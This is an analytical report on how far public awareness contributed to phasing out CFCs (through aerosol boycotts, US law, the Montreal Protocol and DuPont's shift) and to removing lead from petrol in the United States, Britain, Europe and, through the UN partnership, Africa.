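Europe in the 1970s had the same scientific evidence as the United States but reacted differently, which makes it a fairly good test of the effect of publicity. In 1976 aerosols still accounted for 73 per cent of the European Community's sales of the two main CFCs. Sweden decided on a ban in 1977, and aerosol makers in West Germany and Switzerland agreed to cut their CFC use by 30 per cent, but Britain and France did very little. European manufacturers insisted that no alternatives were available, although the sprays they sold in the United States after the ban there contained no CFCs (Andersen et al., 2018).

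The contrast suggests that neither the discovery nor the existence of substitutes was enough to change the market. It does not isolate the effect of public awareness, because European officials were also less worried. The chairman of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution said there was no need for panic. Europe's chemical firms also depended more on aerosols, so they had more to lose.

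Britain moved away from CFC aerosols a decade later. By then scientists had found the ozone hole and governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, after negotiations in which shoppers were only one influence. The campaign group Friends of the Earth urged people to stop buying sprays that contained CFCs. Walker (1990), who worked for the group, credits this campaign in *Food Packaging and the Environment* with cutting the share of aerosols containing CFCs to below 10 per cent by the end of 1989. Another campaigner, Hailes (2020), recalls in *TV clips CFCs and the ozone layer* giving a speech to very hostile executives at the chemical company ICI.

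Parliamentary records support the campaigners' claim that Britain moved away from CFC aerosols without a ban. In June 1988 a minister welcomed the aerosol industry's promise to phase out non-essential CFCs by the end of 1989, but said the government would rather limit supply than single out sprays (Hansard, 1988). A year later, with the industry on course, another minister replied that legislation was "not needed in the circumstances" (Hansard, 1989).

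The treaty is the obvious rival explanation, because manufacturers knew that CFCs would become scarcer and sprays were the easiest place to save them. Nicholas Ridley, the environment secretary, told the Commons in January 1989 that aerosols made up 60 per cent of British CFC use, so moving away from CFCs in aerosols would alone meet the country's Montreal target (Hansard, 1989). But the treaty called for only a 20 per cent cut by 1993, while European aerosol makers agreed in 1989 to a 90 per cent cut by the end of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EC Signs Pact to Cut Use of CFCs*. Some change was coming anyway, and the boycott most plausibly brought it forward by a few years.

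Europeans did not have to give up much when they stopped buying aerosols with CFCs, and they bought more spray cans than ever. Their aerosol production rose by 35 per cent during the 1980s, to three billion cans, according to a history from the industry's federation, FEA (2016).

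## Why governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals

Giving up spray cans had not stopped the growth in other uses of CFCs, so further progress depended on governments. Public awareness influenced governments, mostly indirectly and after a long delay. In the 1970s it probably helped produce an American law on ozone. Because of that law, the Reagan administration had to choose ten years later between a treaty and domestic rules that would bind only American firms. There is less evidence that the public pushed for the treaty in 1987. Awareness also does little to explain why governments agreed to halve CFC production and then, three years later, to end it.

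### A law that outlasted the alarm

In 1977, while spray cans were still in the news, Congress added an ozone clause to the Clean Air Act. It required the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency did not have to wait for proof of damage, and the clause applied to every use of CFCs.

The EPA soon tried to regulate CFCs beyond their use in spray cans. Late in 1979 the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16.5 per cent of the ozone, and in 1980 the agency announced plans to freeze production and issue further rules, according to the NJIT timeline. The effort then stalled. Ronald Reagan, who disliked regulation, became president in 1981, and by 1983 the Academy had cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. Public interest also faded once American sprays no longer contained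 CFCs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the chemical company DuPont's part in the affair. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

But the clause was still in force, and in November 1984 the NRDC sued the EPA, arguing that the agency had called CFCs a threat to health in 1980 and so had a legal duty to control them. The two sides settled, and in May 1986 a judge ordered the EPA to reach a final decision by November 1987, a deadline the court later moved to August 1988. The State Department lawyers Colson and Kennedy noted in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (1987) that the order fixed only the date, so the agency could still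 decide to do nothing. But they doubted that such a decision would survive in court, because officials had already put too much on record about the danger.

By then the American government had also changed its position abroad. In 1983, after William Ruckelshaus took over the EPA, the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC sprays. It already had such a ban, so the proposal required almost nothing new of it. The Europeans refused, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no controls, but the conference that adopted it called for talks on a protocol, to conclude in 1987 if possible. The paper announcing the ozone hole came out two months later.

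### The American decision of June 1987

In November 1986 the State Department authorised its negotiators to seek a freeze on CFCs followed by cuts that could eventually reach 95 per cent. Early the next year opponents elsewhere in the administration, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, questioned the science and the cost and tried to weaken that position. The Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee in charge, could not settle the dispute.

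In *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, chief American negotiator Richard Benedick (1987) warned his superiors that a retreat would damage the country's credibility abroad and cause a "domestic political backlash". He said it could also lead Congress or the courts to impose controls on American firms alone, which he called the worst possible outcome for industry and consumers. The Senate had just voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut of at least half. Secretary of State George Shultz repeated the warning about a backlash in a letter to the attorney general and mentioned "intense" interest from Congress and the media.

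These confidential papers show that senior officials thought a retreat would be unpopular. The case for public pressure would have failed without such evidence, but the evidence does not prove it, because the expected backlash was only one item in a list of arguments meant to win over sceptical colleagues. The options paper that the Domestic Policy Council sent to Reagan cited congressional pressure, the courts and a cost-benefit analysis, but not public opinion. Senators may well have been thinking of their voters when they passed the resolution, but the memos do not show whether they were.

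Most campaigners' accounts include the episode in which Hodel was said to favour "personal protection" over a treaty, which the NRDC told reporters meant hats and sunglasses. In NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, its lawyer David Doniger recalls that public opinion then "moved firmly against CFCs, and industry resistance subsided". At least the part about industry is in the wrong order, because the industry's main lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had accepted the idea of international limits in September 1986, about eight months before the row. Benedick also told the Senate that American firms stayed out of the campaign against the treaty. But his testimony (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*) supports a weaker version of Doniger's story, in which ridicule from Congress, scientists, the press and the public helped bring the matter to Reagan for a decision.

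Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that both the State Department and the EPA supported. One was an automatic cut of 30 per cent to follow a first cut of 20 per cent. No other department had backed the second cut in that form. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which introduces the declassified papers, calls the change "something of a mystery". Shultz had lobbied hard, and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives. Surgeons had removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987. Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, told TIME that the president was supportive, especially once it was clear that business agreed.

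The White House deliberately did not publicise the decision, which suggests that the president was not trying to win votes with it. He may only have wanted to avoid a row.

### Costs and benefits

Sunstein's simpler explanation is that the treaty was a very good bargain for the United States. The EPA estimated that it would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars, at a cost of $21 billion, a ratio of about 170 to 1. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. These figures depend on forecasts of skin cancer up to 2165 and on giving considerable weight to people not yet born. Sunstein's explanation could still be correct if the figures were wrong, as long as officials believed something like them.

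The US president's Council of Economic Advisers was initially sceptical of regulation. In May 1987 it estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut in ozone-depleting chemicals would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. Benedick later wrote that this study was a major break in the dispute.

But the State Department had adopted its position six months before the economists reported, so their study can only have helped to defend it. The study also offered less support for the most contested part of the plan, the additional 30 per cent cut. It estimated that this cut would save another 78,700 lives, about 7 per cent of the total. The economists thought the cut was justified too, but the case was overwhelming only for the freeze and the first cut, which most departments already accepted.

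In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012) replied to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. He argues that a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the UN brought about the treaty despite Reagan's long resistance. He may underrate the economists' help in June 1987, but he is right that the coalition was at work before then.

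### Experts and the ozone hole

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a coalition of experts, which he called an "epistemic community", advised governments and companies and sometimes took over the channels through which decisions were made. He drew on more than 35 interviews and on State Department and UN files. Haas thought the experts' most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because other governments and firms then had to adapt.

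The timing supports Haas's argument. Officials returned to the issue in 1983, when the public was paying almost no attention, and in 1984 about 150 scientists from several countries began a three-volume joint assessment. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist hired by DuPont in the early 1980s, later sat on the panel that confirmed the loss of ozone over the northern hemisphere.

Still, expert advice alone could not settle whether governments should act, because the evidence was incomplete. Benedick testified that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The computer models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them. Governments weighing the same unproven theory reached different decisions.

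During the negotiations, most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Maxwell and Briscoe describe it as a political trigger rather than a scientific one, because a "hole" drew attention in a way that a declining trend could not. In 1986 environmental groups began calling for immediate cuts, and the NRDC proposed ending CFC production worldwide within ten years, as Doniger recalled in Dialogue Earth's *The world's governments saved the ozone layer*.

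The lawsuit and the plan for a protocol both came before the discovery of the ozone hole. Without that discovery, governments might well still have signed an agreement in the late 1980s, perhaps the simple freeze that Europe wanted. It is impossible to say how much of the discovery's influence came through public awareness without better records of what people knew at the time.

### DuPont changes course

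DuPont made over half of America's CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it fought regulation, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant danger. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that commercial interest influenced its later support for regulation more than that promise did.

The loss of the American aerosol market had left CFC producers with too much capacity. Prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade, and by the 1980s the two main CFCs earned DuPont little. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the money and engineering skill to make them. Customers would not pay for an expensive substitute while they could buy cheap CFCs, but governments could create a market for substitutes by limiting the supply of CFCs.

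In June 1986 McFarland and a colleague, Joe Steed, began reviewing the science for DuPont and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. Steed and the director of the industry alliance also believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. On 16 September the alliance announced that it supported considering a global limit on growth, and DuPont then announced its support for international controls.

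DuPont's managers seem to have seen a business opportunity in CFC substitutes only when they expected governments to restrict CFCs. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, by the political scientist Robert Falkner, the company spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. It withdrew the money in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded, and revived the programme in 1986. If substitutes had been an attractive business by themselves, DuPont would have had no reason to stop.

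Profit also doesn't explain how far the treaty went. DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years to make the change. Even after backing the protocol, it maintained that the science justified limiting production but not reducing it immediately. Its change of position weakened the opposition to a treaty, but the pressure for a 50 per cent cut came from elsewhere, mainly the EPA, the State Department and Congress.

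### Britain and France

Most of these explanations look weaker when applied to Britain and France. Their governments had access to the same research, and a British team discovered the ozone hole. Yet in 1985 the British government stopped funding that team's mission, for what Benedick considered obvious political motives, and American chemical manufacturers replaced the money. Britain, France and Italy led the resistance to deep cuts. Expert advice and a dramatic discovery were not enough to persuade the British and French governments, at least at first.

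British and French people were also at risk of skin cancer, so the health benefits cannot explain the difference. The costs differed more, because European firms still sold large amounts of CFCs for aerosols and Britain earned foreign currency by exporting them. Company executives often sat on official European delegations. Benedick recalled finding an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer. Falkner reports that Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

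Public concern also differed between the United States and Europe. Sunstein describes most of the European public as relatively indifferent, whereas ozone had been a political issue in the United States since the early 1970s, when Americans argued over a planned fleet of supersonic airliners (*The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*). Public concern and producers' interests are both consistent with the contrast between the United States and Europe. Their effects are hard to separate because American firms had less to lose in 1987 partly because of the boycott and the aerosol ban.

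West Germany had a major CFC producer, Hoechst, as Britain had Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), but West Germany moved towards controls sooner. Grundmann attributes the European Community's change of position partly to the German Greens, who had recently entered parliament for the first time. This suggests that voters could outweigh a chemical company, although people voted Green for many reasons besides ozone. Grundmann adds that Britain was outmanoeuvred within the Community. According to the notes to Haas's article, a rotating committee of three countries drafted the Community's positions, and it could support tougher controls when Britain was not on it.

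### From a 50 per cent cut to a full phase-out

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs by the late 1990s. Within weeks, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine in the stratosphere and the deepest ozone hole so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group led by NASA, found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter.

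Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, according to the NJIT timeline. Three weeks later, and only days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical because the firm had been preparing for a future without CFCs since 1986 and expected the findings to bring tighter rules. Both accounts could be true, since DuPont's preparations explain why it could leave the business and the panel's report explains the timing of the announcement. The company also cared about its reputation, and its vice-president for external affairs wanted it to announce first and get the largest share of the public credit.

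In September 1988 Lee Thomas called for a complete phase-out (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000 in richer countries and later in poorer ones, with a fund to help the poorer countries pay. By then ICI had come to see substitutes as a commercial opportunity, according to Sunstein, and the British government had dropped its resistance.

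Falkner argues that companies influenced this second stage through "technological power", meaning that governments relied on them to show what was feasible. Producers pooled their safety tests while competing to reach the market first. In 1988 observers expected HFC-134a, a leading replacement, to reach commercial production no earlier than 1993, but a year later DuPont was promising it by the end of 1990. Some electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a new chemical. Public concern was higher by then, especially in Britain, where Friends of the Earth was campaigning against CFC sprays. But the new evidence and the progress on substitutes would probably have brought a tighter treaty even without it.

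### The case against public pressure, and a reply

*Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an essay by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. for Dialogue Earth (then called China Dialogue), makes the bluntest case that the public hardly mattered. Pielke concludes that governments acted without public pressure "or even much awareness of the issue". He summarised the essay on his blog (Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*), citing an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half of those surveyed expressed "serious concern", and people worried more about farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Newspaper coverage had been thin too, with ten leading papers together publishing fewer than 20 stories on ozone every year between 1977 and 1985 except 1982, when the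 New York Times alone ran about 20.

The poll makes it hard to believe that a mass movement forced Reagan to act. But it measured how prominent the issue was in people's minds rather than whether they knew about it. Pollsters also conducted it three months after governments signed the treaty, when some people may have thought the problem was being dealt with.

The newspaper figures are more ambiguous than Pielke suggests. Coverage was thin largely during years when the United States adopted no major new controls and DuPont gave up its research, as one would expect if public attention mattered. But lower scientific estimates and Reagan's election could also explain this lull. The count also stops in 1985, so it leaves out coverage in the two years before Montreal.

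Pielke argues that substitutes made regulation politically possible. DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, well before the treaty. However, Maxwell and Briscoe report that the replacements known by the late 1970s were all too toxic or too expensive to sell. Pielke acknowledges that the threat of regulation helped motivate the search for substitutes. He quotes Karen Litfin, whose book *Ozone Discourses* compares the problem to the chicken and the egg, because substitutes depended on regulation and many people thought regulation depended on the promise of substitutes.

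Early awareness could have helped break that deadlock. When Americans turned against spray cans in 1975, legislators proposed bans and DuPont began paying for research. The concern soon faded, but the 1977 clause remained, and the NRDC used it to force the EPA to make a decision. The papers released with Benedick's memo include a November 1986 request for authority to negotiate. One important goal it listed was to keep American industry from being disadvantaged by rules its foreign competitors didn't have to follow. Downs expected short bursts of public attention to have this kind of lasting effect, and the later steps are well documented.

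The first step, from public concern to regulation, is the least certain. Sunstein says that public concern "spurred" the rules of 1977 and 1978, but Congress had begun hearings before the end of 1974, and scientists were talking to legislators directly. Congress might have passed a similar clause anyway. Each uncertain step also reduces the estimated effect of awareness on the treaty. Suppose that public concern raised the chance of the clause by 40 percentage points, and that the clause raised the chance of a strong treaty by 1990 by 30 points. If awareness mattered only in this way, it raised the chance of the treaty by 40 per cent of 30 points, or 12 points. Both inputs are invented, but the result is not far above the 1 to 10 points that Harrison credited to protests for the stricter rules from 1990. The treaty prevented so much harm that even a 12-point increase in its chance would be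 a large benefit from a few years of public concern.

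## How lead was removed from petrol

American concern about spray cans faded within a few years but left behind a law that campaigners could use later. The first alarm about leaded petrol, in 1924, was also intense, but it left behind almost nothing, and Americans kept burning leaded petrol for another seventy years. Governments eventually acted partly to protect children's health and partly because lead damaged catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. In the United States, protecting the converters accounted for more of the reduction.

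### The alarm of 1924

In 1924, Standard Oil employed 49 people at a New Jersey plant that made tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive. In the last days of October, five of them died and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, a history of the dispute, New York City, Philadelphia and many other cities and states soon banned leaded petrol, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years. In *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Kovarik (1994) counted 124 articles on the subject in seven New York newspapers in the 15 months after the deaths.

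Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the deaths were only a small part of the danger. The workers had breathed the concentrated additive, while motorists used it diluted about a thousand to one. Henderson confused the two at first, but within days he was arguing that the real threat to the public was lead dust building up in the streets. In April 1925, he told an audience that Congress might pass a law if leaded petrol killed enough people soon enough to impress the public. A month later, at a conference called by the US Surgeon General, he predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

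The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors (GM) and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales at the end of the conference while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee took seven months and studied 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful, and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The government never did the research, and sales resumed.

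The alarm had stopped production for more than nine months, but it did not last, for several reasons. The frightening symptoms occurred only in factories, and the companies made those safer. Nobody could see the harm to the public, because a child who had lost a few IQ points looked like any other child, and no independent scientist was measuring the harm. According to Kovarik, press coverage fell substantially after the conference, before the committee reported.

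The companies also controlled most of what people heard afterwards. For the next forty years they paid for nearly all the research, much of it by Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who maintained that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. They had kept the word "lead" out of the product's name and advertising from the start. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered rival sellers to stop calling Ethyl petrol dangerous. A petrol company that advertised its fuel as lead-free in 1936 therefore risked breaking the law, whereas SC Johnson could profit from public worry in 1975 by labelling its sprays as free of CFCs.

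Executives had also told the 1925 conference that nothing else could replace lead. Kovarik's later history, *ETHYL* (2005), shows from company papers that they knew this was false. GM researchers had studied alcohol blends, which drivers in other countries were already using. But the public had no good way to check the claim, and a driver who believed it would have expected a ban on lead to make cars worse.

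Eventually even specialists forgot the dispute. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers in the court cases of 1974 knew about it. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although it had covered the bans of the 1920s. The 1926 committee had asked for regulations, but the Public Health Service only recommended a maximum lead content, which Ethyl accepted voluntarily. No official therefore had a legal duty to reconsider the question, and campaigners had no grounds for a lawsuit like the one the NRDC later brought over ozone.

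### Two routes in the United States

Clair Patterson, a geochemist, reopened the question while trying to measure the age of the Earth. He kept finding stray lead in the laboratory and traced it to human activity. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels of lead in the body for natural ones, and that the typical levels were hundreds of times higher. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. The next year, both men testified to a Senate committee on air pollution.

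The law that followed, the Clean Air Act of 1970, called for 90 per cent cuts in three other pollutants from cars: carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM planned to meet the targets with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum, so in 1974 the EPA required unleaded petrol for cars with converters, starting with the 1975 models. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had a stake in the additive.

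Public awareness played some part in this if Kovarik is right that the Clean Air Act responded to strong public pressure for cleaner air and water. But people were worried about air pollution in general, and nobody had to know anything about lead for the rule to work. Anyone who bought a new car in 1975 was supposed to use unleaded petrol because the car needed it.

The second route was a limit on lead to protect health. The EPA's medical officers wanted a health-based limit partly because someone might invent a converter that lead did not damage. In December 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages, and Ethyl, DuPont and others sued. A panel of judges struck down the order in 1974, but the full appeals court restored it in 1976. The court held in *Ethyl v. EPA* that the agency could act on a risk before anyone had proved actual harm. It also allowed the agency to consider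 lead from petrol together with lead from food, paint and other sources. This matters for any diffuse risk, because those responsible for each source can otherwise defend it by pointing out that it does little damage alone.

In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. It linked higher lead levels to lower IQ, even in children with no obvious signs of poisoning. Researchers elsewhere found similar results. Needleman took part in the events he describes in his history of the subject, written with David Gee, and the lead industry had tried hard to discredit him.

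The limits on lead, in grams per US gallon, became much stricter after Needleman's study:

| Date | Limit | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | None (average about 2.2) | – |
| October 1979 | 0.8, then 0.5 a year later | Average of all petrol, at large refineries |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded petrol only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded petrol only |
| January 1996 | Ban | Petrol for road vehicles |

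The 1982 figure did not weaken the rule, though it appears to. Under the earlier rule, a refiner could meet the average by selling more unleaded petrol, without reducing the lead in its leaded petrol.

Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, compare the two routes. The health limits on refineries accounted for about 36 per cent of the reduction in lead between 1979 and 1988, and the rest came from people replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol. Together they achieved by 1981 what new cars alone would have achieved by about 1987. The limits therefore brought the reduction forward by roughly six years and kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air. Most of the damage lead does to a child's brain is permanent, so the earlier reduction made a large difference to children born in those years.

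Blood tests soon showed the benefit. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and household paint, so petrol does not explain the whole decline. But between 1976 and 1980 refiners halved the amount of lead they used, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent, which is hard to explain without the change in petrol.

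### The attempt to loosen the limits

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol, as part of its drive to reduce regulation. Makers of lead additives argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead was disappearing from petrol anyway, and small refiners said they could not comply in time. In October 1982 the EPA tightened the limits, although most observers had expected it to loosen them.

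Loeb's *Leading the Charge* gives two reasons why many refiners turned against the review. Public opinion was "squarely opposed" to it, and refiners that had already bought equipment to make high-quality unleaded petrol did not want the government to excuse competitors that had not. Newell and Rogers stress the second reason. They add that environmental groups, public health officials and the EPA's own staff fought the change, and that new health evidence from the Centers for Disease Control made it harder to defend.

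Small refiners help distinguish the two explanations. They faced the same public opinion as the large ones but kept opposing the rules, as one would expect if money was decisive. The comparison is imperfect because a large company that sells petrol under its own name may worry more about customers than a small refiner does. Public opinion may have worried the White House more than it changed refiners' minds. The administration's solution was to let refiners that used less lead than the limit sell their unused allowance to those that needed more. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1983), an appeals court found in 1983 that the evidence supported the new 1.1-gram limit.

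The next cut owed a great deal to a few economists at the EPA. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated that having refiners cut lead to 0.1 grams in 1986 would cost $608 million that year. It would save about $600 million on medical treatment and special teaching for children, and motorists would save about $1.1 billion on repairs and fuel. Reductions in other pollution would bring $222 million in benefits, and lower blood pressure in adults would add more than $5 billion. Even without the blood-pressure estimate, which was new and less certain, the benefits were three times the cost.

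The lead economists began work in 1983, before the EPA proposed the cut, and their results led it to propose a faster one. The ozone economists of 1987, by contrast, reported after the State Department had chosen its position. The EPA later reviewed 15 of its own economic analyses and found that the one on lead had produced the largest gain, $6.7 billion. According to Newell and Rogers, the new limit also had wide public support, which presumably made it easier to adopt. But there was plenty of support in 1982 too, when the government did not go nearly as far. The main changes after 1982 were the economic analysis and the evidence on health.

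### Drivers who kept buying leaded petrol

American motorists' choices at the pump give less reason to hope that information will change behaviour. The EPA had required cars with catalytic converters to have a fuel inlet too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump. Yet about 15 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded in the mid-1980s, according to an EPA estimate in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. This practice, called misfuelling, released lead into the air and destroyed the converter, so the pollutants it would have removed escaped too.

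Leaded petrol was about seven cents a gallon cheaper than unleaded, or roughly a dollar on a 15-gallon tank. Some drivers may have misfuelled by mistake, but the inlet made that difficult, so many must have done it on purpose. This report has no survey of what they knew about lead and children. Perhaps they saw the rule as an annoying one about engines. But even a well-informed driver could reason that one more tank of leaded petrol would make no measurable difference to any child, which is the problem Olson described. The spray-can boycott didn't test whether people would pay more to avoid such a diffuse harm, because the safer sprays were usually cheaper.

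Awareness does not explain why the 85 per cent complied either, since the narrow fuel inlet left them little choice. The EPA did not rely on persuading the rest. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) gave fuel switching and engine tampering as two major reasons for the 0.1-gram limit. With so little lead allowed, leaded petrol would lose much of its price advantage and fuel switching would do less damage.

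### The British campaign of 1982–83

Britain offers the strongest evidence that public pressure helped remove lead from petrol. In 1981 the government decided to cut lead from 0.40 to 0.15 grams per litre (about 0.57 grams per US gallon) and ruled out lead-free petrol. The health and environment ministries had wanted to go further, but lost to the transport and energy ministries and the Treasury. An expert committee under Patrick Lawther had reported in 1980 that it could not reach clear conclusions about the effects of small amounts of lead on children's intelligence. Several members later disowned that statement as too timid.

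A new group, the Campaign for Lead-Free Air (CLEAR), then began lobbying politicians and publicising the research, with money from a millionaire supporter. In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended that all new cars run on lead-free petrol as soon as practicable. The government accepted the recommendation within half an hour of its publication.

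Nigel Haigh, who wrote the account of European policy in Needleman and Gee's chapter, is fairly certain that the government moved so quickly because of the campaign and an approaching general election. This is plausible, because the same government had rejected lead-free petrol two years earlier, and ministers facing voters had a reason to avoid a dispute over harm to children's brains. Without the campaign, ministers might have accepted the Commission's report after a year of argument, or shelved it. It is less clear whether the campaign also caused the recommendation. Haigh thinks it may have prompted the Commission to study lead, but the Commission's chairman, Richard Southwood, disagreed.

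After accepting the report, Britain still needed the other member states to agree to a change, because European Community law did not let any member require less than 0.15 grams of lead a litre. The European Commission's first response was negative. By coincidence, Germans were alarmed at the time about dying forests, which they blamed partly on car exhausts. The German government wanted cars to have catalytic converters, which reduce nitrogen oxides but need unleaded petrol. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark backed the British proposal, and a 1985 directive required every member state to have unleaded petrol on sale by October 1989.

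Haigh thinks the directive might have failed or come later without either the British or the German concern. Germany would probably have asked for unleaded petrol even if CLEAR had never existed. But member states had to agree unanimously, and Britain had Europe's largest lead-additive plant, owned by Associated Octel. The campaign's greatest effect may have been to turn Britain from a country that could have blocked the directive into its sponsor.

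### Sales and fuel taxes

The campaign did much less to change what British drivers bought. Few bought unleaded petrol until 1987, four years after the government's promise, when the government began taxing it less than leaded. Use then increased. Erik Millstone, who wrote the chapter's account of Britain, says the tax cut was meant to help the spread of catalytic converters and was not a response to the evidence on children. He notes that Britain was even then one of the last industrialised countries to take up unleaded petrol. Drivers who had followed CLEAR's campaign closely in 1983 still needed a garage that sold unleaded petrol and an engine that could use it.

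Germany's record shows the effect of price and supply more clearly, because its government changed them in steps. Unleaded petrol went on sale in October 1984 with a tax advantage, and in 1985 every filling station had to stock it. In 1986 a larger tax advantage made it cheaper than leaded petrol, and its market share rose steadily. By 1995 more than four-fifths of petrol sold in Germany was unleaded, as it was in Austria, the Netherlands and the Nordic members of the European Union. The share was still below 30 per cent in France, Greece and Portugal.

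Drivers in France, Greece and Portugal could buy unleaded petrol by then, since the directive required it. Åsa Löfgren and Henrik Hammar, in a study cited in Needleman and Gee's chapter, found that the two most important factors in the decline of leaded petrol were its higher price and the spread of cars with converters. They found that information also helped, but the useful information was that unleaded petrol would not damage a car without a converter. Countries with higher taxes on lead may have had them because their voters cared more about the environment. If so, public concern affected sales more through taxes than through drivers' choices at the pump.

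### The UN partnership

When the UNEP campaign began in 2002, the United States and western Europe had nearly finished removing lead, but 117 countries still allowed leaded petrol. UNEP ran the campaign through the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, a group of 73 governments, companies, charities and other bodies. Rob de Jong, who headed UNEP's transport work, said in BBC's *Climate change*, an article on past environmental successes, that the campaign had "heavily invested in public awareness" and in community action. In *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*, the NRDC also claims a leading part.

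De Jong described what the campaign spent money on, but that does not show what worked. *Finally, the end of leaded gas* (Lobet, 2021) gives more detail from De Jong and others. In that account, the campaign mostly had to persuade ministers and officials. A single briefing, which put the cost of leaded petrol at 1.2 per cent of national income, persuaded Luc Gnacadja, then environment minister of Benin. UNEP staff showed other ministers a map with the lead-free countries in blue, and the ministers asked why their own countries were still red.

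The biggest difference between countries was whether they refined their own petrol. An importer could order unleaded, which refineries in richer countries had been making for decades, while a country with an old refinery might have to pay to upgrade it. Kenya had a refinery, so UNEP went first to its neighbours Rwanda, Burundi, Uganda and Tanzania. The four governments told Kenya that they would buy their fuel elsewhere unless it supplied unleaded.

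The dates also count against public awareness as the main cause. In June 2001, before the partnership existed, 25 sub-Saharan countries agreed in Dakar to phase out leaded petrol. The World Bank had been recommending a worldwide phase-out since 1996. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* reports that many governments had already made the political decision but did not know how to carry it out. They were unsure about alternatives to lead, costs, refineries and the effect on cars. Foreign experts and money could help with those problems in ways that greater public concern could not.

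Public information did help to address drivers' worries about their cars. Many drivers had old, often second-hand cars and had heard that these would run properly only on leaded petrol, so the partnership trained pump attendants to tell them otherwise. It also paid for blood tests in Ghana, Kenya, Hungary and Serbia, and used the results to persuade people that removing lead worked. Without this work, some governments might have faced angry motorists and delayed. The cars were also becoming less of an obstacle, because used cars imported from America or western Europe were increasingly likely to have been designed for unleaded petrol.

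The African countries that stopped using leaded petrol between 2002 and 2006 differed greatly in press freedom, literacy and the strength of their campaign groups, so public pressure is unlikely to have peaked in all of them within four years. A joint decision by governments and a ready supply of unleaded petrol are a better explanation. But nobody seems to have surveyed what people in these countries knew about lead before and after the campaign, so awareness could have played a larger role.

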